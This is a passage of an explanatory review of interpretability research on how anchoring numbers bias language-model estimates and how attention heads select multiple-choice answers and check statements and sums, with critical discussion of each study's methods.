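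| Model | Shift in estimate, low anchor | Shift in estimate, high anchor | $\Delta m$, low anchor | $\Delta m$, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

The options in the question about days span 34 days, so a shift of 0.202 would raise the estimate by about seven days, and a shift of 0.042 by less than a day and a half. The change of −2.29 logits in the base Qwen model reduces the probability of the correct option, relative to the anchor option, to about a tenth of what it was.

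In all four models, low anchors lower the average estimate and high anchors raise it, compared with a control that contains no number. The models must therefore be responding to the number's value and not just to its presence.

But the effect depends on how many options the question offers. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's estimate moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions. With two options it did so on only 2%, and a high anchor lowered the estimate by 0.42 of the range on average. A simple rule such as "choose the number you have just seen" would not explain this reversal. Owusu and colleagues chose nine options partly because smaller sets gave unstable results.

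The logit difference $m$ also leaves out seven of the nine options, so Owusu and colleagues checked whether questions with a larger drop in $m$ also had a larger shift in the estimate. For high anchors, the rank correlation was 0.73 in the base Qwen model and 0.75 in the base Llama model, but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Explaining $m$ may therefore do little to explain why that model's estimates moved.

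### Confident answers move less

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, examined which answers an anchor shifts most. They used 50 questions from the same collection and the same four models, plus two "distilled" models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared the probabilities of the nine numbers themselves, rather than of letter choices, with and without the slot-machine sentence.

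They defined certainty as the highest probability a model gave to any option without an anchor. The more certain a model was, the less probability the anchor moved between options. Accuracy made no detectable difference once they accounted for certainty, so the anchor moved about as much probability when a model was confidently wrong as when it was confidently right.

Confident models may move less partly because of the softmax. Suppose an anchor always adds 2 to the logit of its own option. If all nine options start out equally likely, the anchor option rises from 11% to 48%. If the model already gives 95% to another option and divides the rest equally, the anchor option rises from 0.6% to 4.4%. The same addition to the logit produces a gain nearly ten times as large, in percentage points, in the first case. So smaller shifts in confident models don't show that anything in them counteracts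 the anchor.

When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models, certainty predicted resistance to the anchor better in the instruction-tuned and distilled versions than in the base versions. Individual base models also moved less when they were more certain. The pooled result for base models may be weaker because the same level of certainty means different things in different models.

High anchors had more effect than low ones, and instruction tuning seemed to widen this gap. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the estimate moved towards a high anchor on 86% of questions but towards a low anchor on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. Much of this model's movement with low anchors may therefore be general instability rather than anchoring.

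Low certainty is at most part of the reason an anchor sways a model's answer. It explains why a small push could have a large effect, but not why the push was towards 49.

### How much of the effect a circuit restores

Owusu and colleagues trace how an anchor shifts the model's answer by treating the model as a network. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges carry one component's output to a later one.

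Path patching, which Hanna and colleagues used on the year task, can test one connection at a time, but testing them all would take too many runs. Attribution patching estimates the results instead. If a component's activity is $a$ in the control run and $a'$ in the anchored run, the estimated effect of swapping one for the other is

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ describes how $m$ responds to very small changes in $a$, so the estimate can be poor when the anchor changes the activity a lot. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts' token vectors. Owusu and colleagues abbreviate node attribution patching as NAP and edge attribution patching as EAP, and add "-IG" when they use integrated gradients.

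They then keep the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the nodes or edges as a circuit, $C_k$, and test it by actually patching the model. The model runs on the control prompt. Activity inside the circuit stays as it is, and activity from the anchored run replaces everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the lost logit difference that the circuit restores:

$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}$$

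Here $m(N)$ is the value for the whole model on the control prompts, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the value when the circuit is empty and all the activity comes from the anchored runs.

Suppose the correct option leads the anchor option by 3 logits in the control run and by 1 in the anchored run. If keeping 5% of the connections at their control values gives a lead of 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.9. A circuit that leaves the lead at 1 scores 0, and one that raises it to 3.4 scores 1.2 because the lead is then larger than in the control run.

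A high score means that the anchor has little effect on $m$ when these connections behave as if the number were masked, even though the rest of the model still carries activity from the anchored prompt. It does not show that the circuit could produce the whole effect alone. Testing that would require the opposite experiment, with anchored activity inside the circuit and control activity everywhere else.

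Owusu and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the nodes or edges to all of them, and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the lowest and highest areas across the four models and both anchors.

| Method | What it ranks | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| NAP | single components | 0.36–0.67 |
| NAP-IG | single components | 0.60–0.71 |
| EAP | connections | 0.84–0.96 |
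| EAP-IG | connections | 0.92–0.97 |
| Random choice | connections | 0.25–0.33 |

Circuits built from connections clearly do better. The best contrast is between EAP-IG and NAP, but methods that use the same kind of gradient also differ considerably. Owusu and colleagues conclude that pathways explain anchoring better than isolated "biased" components do.

That seems like good practical advice, but the result may have little to do with anchoring. A connection is smaller than a component, so a method that ranks connections can keep the useful part of a head's output and discard the rest. Earlier work found the same advantage on other tasks.

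The area also overstates how complete the circuits are at small sizes. Random connections score about 0.25, even though they restore almost nothing at 5%. This is probably because the last two sizes tested are 50% and 100%, and a straight line from 0 to 1 between those points adds 0.25 to the area. Half of the maximum score also comes from circuits that contain at least half of the model's connections.

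Results at a fixed circuit size are more informative. With 5% of connections, EAP-IG circuits restored between 86% and 107% of the gap for high anchors. For low anchors, they restored 92% in the base Qwen model, 89% in its instruction-tuned version, 68% in the base Llama model and 41% in its instruction-tuned version. These results strongly support the claim that a few connections carry most of the effect in Qwen, but support it less well in Llama.

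### The part attention plays

Attention heads must have carried information about the slot-machine number to the answer's position. The circuits can show more about the roles of heads and MLP layers. For the two base models, the table gives the percentage of all connections that are of each kind, and the same percentage among the 5% of connections that EAP-IG ranked highest for high anchors.

| Connection | All, Qwen | Top 5%, Qwen | All, Llama | Top 5%, Llama |
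|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to attention | 95.0 | 68.7 | 95.7 | 80.3 |
| Attention to MLP | 1.2 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| MLP to attention | 3.4 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| MLP to MLP | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Most of the selected connections run between attention components, but so do nearly all the connections in the model. In the Qwen model, only about 4% of attention-to-attention connections made the top 5%, compared with about 44% of connections from attention to MLP layers and 29% from MLP layers to attention. An MLP layer is a single large component, whereas an attention layer contains many heads, so each MLP connection is likely to carry more. Even so, the circuits suggest that MLP layers transform the number on its way to the answer, much as they do when GPT-2 reads a 5 and predicts a 6, and that heads don't simply pass it along.

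The analysis ranks connections between components but doesn't record which tokens the heads attended to, so it doesn't identify which head read the slot-machine number. A head like 9.1 in GPT-2, which reads the latest numeral, might not read that number, because the options come after the slot machine and also contain numerals.

Low and high anchors affect the answer through mostly the same connections. In each model, about two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for one anchor are also in the top 5% for the other. A circuit found with low anchors restores nearly as much of the high-anchor effect as a circuit found with high anchors, and vice versa. This would make sense if the shared connections carried the anchor's value and a later part of the model turned that value into a higher or lower estimate.

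Instruction tuning changes the route more. In the base Qwen model, its own 5% circuit restored 92% of the low-anchor effect, while a circuit of the same size from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. In the instruction-tuned version, the base model's circuit restored 186% of the effect. The area score caps such overshoots at 1, so an 86% overshoot scores the same as restoring the effect exactly. Anyone who wanted to reduce anchoring by changing these connections would have to check them again after further training.

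When an answer was swayed in this experiment, we can say that the number on the slot machine changed the model's choice and that a limited set of connections carried most of the measured effect. This doesn't show that the model took the number for a hint about the answer, because a circuit that makes that mistaken inference could have the same faithfulness as one that just favours familiar numbers.

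### Does the effect begin in early layers?

Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it arises mainly in early layers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions on which it had shown anchoring, six with a comparison and four with an irrelevant number. They added noise to the vectors of important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, then restored the original activity at one token and one layer at a time and measured how far the model's prediction recovered.

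Restoring the anchor token helped in layers before the middle of the model and had almost no effect in later layers. The anchor generally mattered less than the words naming the question's subject. In the comparison questions, the model's own earlier reply of "higher" or "lower" had hardly any effect.

The anchor may still influence the model despite the lack of a late effect at its position, because heads may already have copied the number to other positions. Restoring the original position would then come too late. The attention results have a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues restored what the heads had written at the anchor token, which is information from the tokens before it, so their results don't measure what the heads at the answer position read from the anchor.

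The measure also counts any change in the predicted probabilities, whether or not it shifts them toward the anchor. With ten questions, we can conclude at most that this model relies on the anchor token's own position mainly in its early layers.

Owusu and colleagues found a compatible result in the Llama models, where the most important connections started in earlier layers. In the Qwen models, they started in the middle and later layers. If the difference holds up in other models, "shallow" is a better description of Llama than of anchoring in general.

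### A buyer, a seller and ten heads

The slot-machine study followed connections without looking at attention weights. Takenami (武並), Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the weights in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs"). They had one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct sell a product to another. The buyer's instructions contained a target price, and the seller's opening price was the anchor.

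Takenami and colleagues ran the negotiations under three conditions. In the first, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, they instructed it to use anchoring. In the third, they also warned the buyer, in its instructions, that the seller would do this. They suspected that some of the model's 2,560 heads attend too much to the seller's price and too little to the buyer's own target, and they used the warning to find those heads.

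For each head, they first averaged its attention weights from the tokens of one utterance, $S_k$, to the tokens of another sentence, $S$:

$$A(S_k\to S)=\frac{1}{|T_k|\,|T|}\sum_{i\in T_k}\sum_{j\in T}a_{ij}$$

Here $T_k$ and $T$ are the sets of token positions in the two sentences. The head's preference for the seller's price over the buyer's target, averaged over the $K$ utterances in the dialogue, is

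$$P=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[A(S_k\to S_{\text{price}})-A(S_k\to S_{\text{target}})\bigr].$$

They then measured how much the warning reduces this preference over $N$ pairs of negotiations:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(P_n^{\text{no warning}}-P_n^{\text{warning}}\bigr)$$

The ten heads with the highest $\Delta P$ became the "anchoring heads". Two invented heads illustrate a weakness of this selection:

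| Head | Price, no warning | Target, no warning | Price, warning | Target, warning | $\Delta P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Head A matches the hypothesis because it attends more to the price than to the target until the warning shifts its attention towards the target. Head B hardly attends to the price, yet it ranks higher because the warning makes it attend more to the target. Suppressing head B would deprive the buyer of information about its own goal. The score rises with the change in attention, so a high score alone doesn't show that a head attended more to the anchor than to the target before the warning.

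The two negotiations in each pair also contain different dialogue, because the model generates new replies after the warning. Some heads may have shifted their attention in response to those replies.

To suppress the ten heads, Takenami and colleagues multiplied their output by 0.01. They measured the buyer's success as

$$\frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\text{target}}},$$

where $p$ is the final price and $p_{\max}$ is the most the buyer should accept. The score is 1 if the buyer gets its target price, 0 if it pays its maximum and negative if it pays more than that. The table gives the results on 130 scenarios that they had not used to choose the heads or to set the strength of the suppression.

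| Buyer | No anchoring instruction | Seller told to anchor | Seller told to anchor, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 ± 0.67 | −0.55 ± 0.60 | −0.34 ± 0.59 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 ± 0.57 | −0.56 ± 0.61 | −0.35 ± 0.56 |
| Ten anchoring heads suppressed | −0.03 ± 0.57 | −0.42 ± 0.56 | −0.26 ± 0.61 |

If the buyer's target is $80 and its maximum is $100, a score of −0.55 means it pays $111. Suppressing the anchoring heads lowers this to $108.40, while suppressing the random heads has almost no effect. A warning alone lowers the price more, to $106.80. The suppression had little effect on general tests of knowledge and conversation, so it doesn't seem to have damaged the model broadly.

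Takenami and colleagues conclude that the ten heads cause anchoring, but the improvement of 0.13 is small compared with the spread of about 0.6. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the two sets of negotiations are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. The paper, which was not peer reviewed, reports no significance test. Comparing the results scenario by scenario might give a clearer answer.

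The buyer also did slightly better with the heads suppressed when the seller had no instruction to anchor. The instruction lowers the unchanged buyer's result by 0.46 and the altered buyer's by 0.39, so only about half of the 0.13 improvement is specific to instructed anchoring. The rest may still involve anchoring, because an ordinary seller also opens with a price that may act as an anchor, or the altered buyer may just bargain a little harder in general.

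The random heads are a useful but limited control. There was only one set, and it did not match the anchoring heads by layer. Three of the ten anchoring heads are in layers 1 to 3, while the earliest random head is in layer 7. Removing early heads can have wide effects, as the sequence experiments in OLMo 1B showed. Takenami and colleagues also used 64 other scenarios to choose the combination of number of anchoring heads and suppression strength that reduced anchoring most.

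The experiment also didn't directly test their hypothesis about attention. Suppressing a head's output removes everything the head read, including anything from the buyer's target, and leaves its attention weights in that layer unchanged. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) instead scaled down the attention weights on one of two people in an ambiguous question. A similar change to the weights on the seller's price would show whether attention to the price costs the buyer money.

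The attention measurements helped find heads whose output may affect the deal, but they have not shown that the buyer overpaid because these heads attended to the seller's price.

### Tokens that have already appeared

An anchor might also sway the answer simply by appearing in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give higher logits to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Llama-3.1-8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", but putting the word "Asia" in front makes "Asia" a strong competitor. Even random words become more likely, often by a factor of 10 to 100, although most remain very improbable.

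Entrainment only requires that a token has appeared earlier, whereas an induction head needs a match between the current token and an earlier one. Meaning still affects the size of the effect, since false statements in the prompt cause more entrainment than true ones.

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by giving every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and training the switches. The training rewarded settings that raised the correct answer's logit relative to the distracting token's, and it penalised switching off many heads. For questions about capital cities, training switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows the average logits with all heads on and with these 36 off.

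| Token | No distraction, all heads on | Distraction, all heads on | Distraction, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct city | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Distracting city | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |

Switching off the heads removes the whole rise in the distracting city's logit. It also widens the correct city's lead to 13.2 logits, compared with 10.8 without any distraction. The training reward has no upper limit, so the search can also select heads that widen the lead for some other reason. When Niu and colleagues switched off the same heads on prompts without a distraction, the lead grew too, from 10.8 to 11.6.

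The search found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, which Niu and colleagues took to mean that the heads are specific to each task. Two later studies suggest that the sets overlap a good deal. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that whole sentences from the prompt also become more likely, though less so in larger models. They reduced the effect by switching off 2% to 4% of heads, all of which the search had selected for at least half of the 16 kinds of fact.

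In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched for heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 19 kinds of relation. They scored each set of heads by dividing the improvement in the correct answer's lead by how much the distraction had reduced that lead, so 1 means full recovery. Eighty heads found on a mixture of relations scored 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads found on the same relation as the test. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected scored 0.08. Head sets still worked better on related kinds of fact than on unrelated ones, so the shared heads aren't the whole mechanism.

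Given these results, a model may give some wrong answers simply because the answer's token was in the prompt. This could explain part of what Owusu and Feldman saw, because their models scored the numbers themselves, and "79" may gain probability just because the slot machine stopped on 79. It can't fully explain the multiple-choice results, where the model answers with a letter. All nine letters are in both prompts, and seeing "49" doesn't by itself favour the letter beside that option, so some further step has to connect the number with its letter.

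Niu and colleagues tested distraction on facts such as capital cities, not numerical estimates, so it isn't known whether the same heads are involved in anchoring. Copying the anchor should also affect the answers to an open-ended question differently from a real shift in the estimate. After a slot machine stops on 49, copying should make "49" more likely and leave the probabilities of "48" and "50" roughly unchanged, while a shift in the estimate should make all three more likely.

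## Correct answers and false sums: why a head attends to the right token

The models answered the slot-machine questions with a letter, but the experiments didn't show how a model gets from an option to the letter beside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to do this when it answers "B" to "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. As with "Aunt Sally", an earlier Anthropic analysis traced the answer back to the copied token, here the "B" label, but didn't explain why the heads read from option B rather than the other two.

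Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, to investigate why a head attends to the right token. They also applied the method to short statements, including a sum, that the model had to judge true or false.

### A "correct answer" feature

They started from a four-step hypothesis:

1. Heads copy the information "B" from the label to the "1945" token.
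2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on "1945".
3. At the final position, a head's query matches that feature, so the head attends to "1945" and copies the "B" information from there.
4. Later heads use this information to attend to the "B" label itself.

A fairly small group of heads linked option B to the answer. "Correct answer" features on the key side contributed to their attention scores. The query side's contribution came partly from the constant term, which is the same on every text, and partly from features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due.

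As an invented example, suppose the "correct answer" feature has a strength of 3 on option B and 0 on the others. The constant term multiplies this strength by 0.5, and the multiple-choice features raise the multiplier by 1, to 1.5. Option B then scores 4.5 and the others 0, so B gets 98% of the attention that goes to the three options. Nothing in this query refers to 1945 or to the war, so the preference for B comes entirely from the keys.

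Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side for option B, and in two other experiments they also added them to option A or option C. The model's answer moved with the features, which is good evidence for the match in step 3. It is weaker evidence about where the match happens, because the researchers changed the features over a whole stretch of text, from an option's content through the next option's label. For option B, this stretch runs from "1945" to "(C)", and the heads could have read from any token in it.

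The analysis explains much less about why the model treated 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend both on a feature at the same token for 1945 as the end of the war and on "end of World War 2" features in the question. But the researchers couldn't trace the links from the question because those links ran through error terms, the part of the residual stream that the feature dictionary failed to capture. Someone who asks why the model chose 1945 over 1865 mostly wants to know about this step.

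### Multiple choice in open models

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments directly. Several groups have found related mechanisms in other models, though.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The probes used the model's activity at the newline after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. Their predictions were good from the middle layers onwards. A probe trained on school science questions also worked on questions about colours.

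To test whether the model uses this signal, they took two versions of a question and gave the right answer a different letter in each. Suppose the right answer, "white", is option A in the first version and option B in the second. They copied only the part of the activity that the probe reads, from option A in the first version to option A in the second, where A is a wrong colour. They did the same for B. A score of 1 means that the logit of "A" rose all the way to its value in the first version.

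| Model | Labels swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.38 |

When they instead copied the signal from "white" to "white", the scores were between −0.28 and 0.05. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied more to the letter than to the content. A simpler reading is that "white" was the correct option in both versions, so it already had the signal and the copy added nothing. If that is right, marking a wrong option as correct shifts the two open models towards that option's letter, much as it did in the very similar experiment on Haiku.

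Another probe could identify the winning option's position in the list as soon as the model had read the last option, but the winner's letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. When the researchers altered the winner signal right after the last option, the answer hardly changed, even though the probe could already identify the winner there. To change the answer, they had to alter the signal at the final token, an opening parenthesis.

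Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, had already traced the choice of letter to attention in one to three middle layers of three open models. In Olmo 7B, a single head in layer 24 produced most of the effect. The MLP layers raised the logits of all the answer letters about equally. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen at first favoured letters from A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels several layers later. This is consistent with the models first selecting a position in the list and then looking up its label.

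### Does the query or the key name the answer?

In Haiku, the query seems to be generic and the keys determine the choice. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a different arrangement in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Its "correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of that option and supply information for the queries of the correct letter heads.

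The researchers split each query and key into its average over many questions and the deviation from that average:

$$q\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta k_j+\delta q\cdot\delta k_j$$

The first two terms are the same for every option, so only the last two can favour one option over another. A constant query for correct answers, as in Haiku, would favour an option through $\bar q\cdot\delta k_j$. In Chinchilla's correct letter heads, that term contained no significant information about the answer, and the heads picked out the correct option through $\delta q\cdot\delta k_j$. The query apparently encoded something like "the second item in the list", and each key encoded the label's place in the list.

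This account is incomplete. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss in performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla was bad at questions with those labels anyway.

More recent results from four open model families look more like those from Haiku. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, approximated the scores of a few important heads by multiplying one number from the query by one number from each option's key. The query's number was positive on every prompt they tested, so the option with the highest key number got the most attention. They could steer the model to any of the four options by changing that key number. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses the query-key scores of selected heads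 to read off an answer, usually at the newline after each option.

Both arrangements could exist in one model. Some heads might find the preferred option through its key, and later heads might use that option's place in the list to find its label. This would match steps 3 and 4 of the hypothesis about Haiku.

Sun and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the name "correct answer". Their prompts contained a passage arguing for a wrong option. When the passage misled the model, the key feature favoured the wrong option, the heads attended to it, and the model gave its letter. In one Llama-3 head, restoring only the attention pattern from a run without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output. The head copied whichever option it attended to, and the feature recorded which option the model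 favoured, whether or not it was correct. The features in Haiku may also represent the answer the model would give. The World War II question can't distinguish the two meanings, because Haiku answered it correctly.

### Judging a statement about a banana

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

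The researchers traced "Yes" back to a "correct answer" feature and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" to a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Both paths led back to the "banana" token. The features used there differed slightly, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The clear difference was in which heads carried the information. The researchers call the heads in the yellow case concordance heads and those in the red case discordance heads.

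Each head reads from "banana" while the model is processing the colour word, so the colour supplies the query and the banana supplies the key. The two colours have opposite effects on the attention scores:

| Query side | Key side | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" features | "banana" features | score rises | score falls |
| "red" features | "banana" features | score falls | score rises |

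When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns what it reads there into a "plausible property" feature, while a discordance head turns it into a "discordant statement" feature. An induction head's attention determines which token it copies, but these two kinds of head attend to the same token, and the resulting feature depends on which kind attends to it. The comparison takes place at the colour word, so looking only at the later position just before "Yes" would miss it.

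The heads' weights support this description without relying on feature labels. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means the attention score rises when the query and key positions share a direction, and a negative one means it falls.

### Turning Yes into No

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues left the word "yellow" in the prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

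Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" took larger changes to the concordance heads than the opposite flip took in the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads respond to different aspects of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only when all of them indicate the statement is correct. One sign of an error may be enough for it to answer "No". People do something similar when they see that 24 × 4 can't be 1,023,331 without working out the product.

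That is a reasonable guess, but the asymmetry would also appear if the model leaned towards "No". Suppose the model answers "Yes" when a total is above zero, and the total starts at −2. Concordance adds 3 for a true statement, and discordance subtracts 2 for a false one.

| Statement | Total | Change needed to flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | −2 + 3 = 1 | discordance at just over half its usual strength |
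| False | −2 − 2 = −4 | concordance at over four thirds of its usual strength |

The second flip is harder even if the 3 comes from one head making one check. Steering strengths in different heads are also hard to compare, because their outputs may differ in size. A more direct test would be to switch off one concordance head at a time on true statements. If every check has to succeed, switching off any one of these heads should produce "No".

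### Eighteen plus five

Haiku also answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when a 6 replaces the 5. The same two groups of heads attend from "23" back to the second number in the sum. The concordance heads attend to it more when it is 5, and the discordance heads attend to it more when it is 6.

The main query-side feature was for numbers that are 5 apart. It raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores when combined with the "5" feature, and did the reverse when combined with the "6" feature. The model seemed to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart, much as it might recognise a sequence that goes up in fives, and to check whether the second number was a 5. Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that it had added 18 and 5 and then compared the result with the 23 in the prompt.

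In one sense this is calculation. The model has a valid way to check the sum, because 23 is five more than 18 exactly when 18 + 5 = 23. But the method may only work for intervals that the model represents well. The model could plausibly have a feature for numbers five apart, but it is less likely to have one for numbers 447 apart. The method could therefore fail on larger sums that the model can add correctly.

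The attention from "23" to "5" also shows only the end of the process. For an interval feature to be active at "23", something must already have brought information about the 18 to that position. The concordance heads' attention pattern would show the 23 and the 5, but not that the 18 was involved.

The evidence for the sum is weaker than for the banana. Kamath and colleagues describe attention patterns and feature pairs for it, but their steering experiment used the banana prompt. Changing the 18 would be a good way to test whether the heads use the interval. In "17+5=23?" the last two numbers are the same, but the interval from 17 to 23 is 6. If the heads use the interval, the concordance heads should stop attending to the 5 and the discordance heads should start. If they have only learned that 5 and 23 often appear together in sums, the change should make little difference. In "28+5=33?"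 the interval is 5 again, so the concordance heads should attend to the 5 as they did in the original sum.

### Heads that compare two numerals

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found heads that make a cruder check. They gave four open models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short solutions to word problems and asked whether each was valid. A solution contained a sum, such as 5 + 8 = 13, and then a conclusion, such as "Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They put an error in the sum or the conclusion. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, about 250 connections were enough to reproduce the model's judgements on errors in the sum, and 53 for errors in the conclusion.

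Many of these connections involved what the researchers call consistency heads. Head 12.2 of that Qwen model attends from the digits in the conclusion to the matching digits in the sum. Each digit is a separate token, and every result in the experiment was between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched. When the sum gave 13 and the conclusion gave 16, the head attended strongly between the two 1s but not between the 3 and the 6.

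A head like this can't detect an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer. If the text contains "5 + 8 = 16" and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the results match, and head 12.2 has the same high attention as in a correct solution. The model usually missed such errors too. The researchers tested it on pairs of solutions, one correct and one with the same error in both places. It judged both solutions correctly in only 12% of pairs, mostly because it accepted the wrong solutions as valid. Yet all four models gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sums themselves.

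The heads appear to be a cause of these failures. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the activity of six consistency heads from a prompt with an error only in the sum into a prompt with the same error in both places. The model then recognised many more of the errors, but copying the activity of six other heads, chosen at random, didn't have this effect. One limitation is that in the original search the two numbers disagreed in every solution with an error and agreed in every correct one. Comparing the numbers was enough to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the search was likely to find heads that compare them. The failures on repeated errors are separate evidence that the models had little else to rely on.

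### Computing a sum too late to check it

Bertolazzi and colleagues think a small model that can add 5 and 8 may still accept 16 because it checks the answer too early. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct result from the residual stream only in higher layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) suggests similar timing for three-digit sums. Its probes for the first digit of the model's own answer improved in later layers, which fits earlier findings that the last MLP layers compute such answers.

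The researchers tested the idea by adding the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81% (presumably percentage points), and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much.

This may work because of where the activity is added. In "5 + 8 = 16", the model predicts the second digit while processing the "1", so by layer 22 that position should contain its own prediction, "3". Adding the layer-22 activity at the next position puts the expected "3" alongside the written "6" before the consistency heads compare the digits. That activity may also contain other useful information, so the experiment doesn't prove that the digit alone makes the difference. But it shows that the model had computed something that would have exposed the error and didn't use it in its judgement. A model that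 writes out its own working first might avoid the problem, because the recomputed sum would then be in the text for a consistency head to compare.

Kamath and colleagues consider their results consistent with these. Both studies suggest that models use different mechanisms to compute answers and to check them, but the checks are not equally good. Haiku's prompt has no second copy of the result, and its concordance heads respond to whether the interval fits the number being added, which would catch "18 + 6 = 23". A head that only compares two written results would miss this error if both were 23.

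Attention between two numerals can therefore accompany different operations. A head may be fetching a number for later layers to add, testing whether an interval fits, or comparing two digits. Head 12.2 has nearly the same pattern on a correct solution as on one that contains the same error twice, so its pattern can't be evidence that the model did the sum. Researchers would have better evidence if they found an intermediate result inside the model and showed that changing it changes the answer.

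More attention to a statement doesn't mean a better judgement about it, either. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models questions about false claims, such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" In all ten, the last token of the prompt gave the claim a larger share of its attention when the model answered wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine, even after controlling for the claim's length. The measure averages over every head, so a few heads that checked the claim would barely affect it.

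## One head with several jobs

Multiple-choice questions make up very little of the text a model reads, so a head that selects answers to them probably does something else most of the time. Kamath and colleagues described such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku only on the prompts they were studying. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, an Anthropic team that included several of the same researchers, examined one of these heads and a few others on a broad sample of text. They used HeadVis, a tool that shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and the feature pairs behind its attention scores. They conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

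### Why "776" attends to "1"

Old emails and scanned books often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model continuing such a text has to predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Haiku does this. The model estimates how many characters the current line has, compares that with the width of earlier lines and works out whether the next word fits. One early-layer head attends from each newline to the newline before it, which helps the model compute the width of the line in between.

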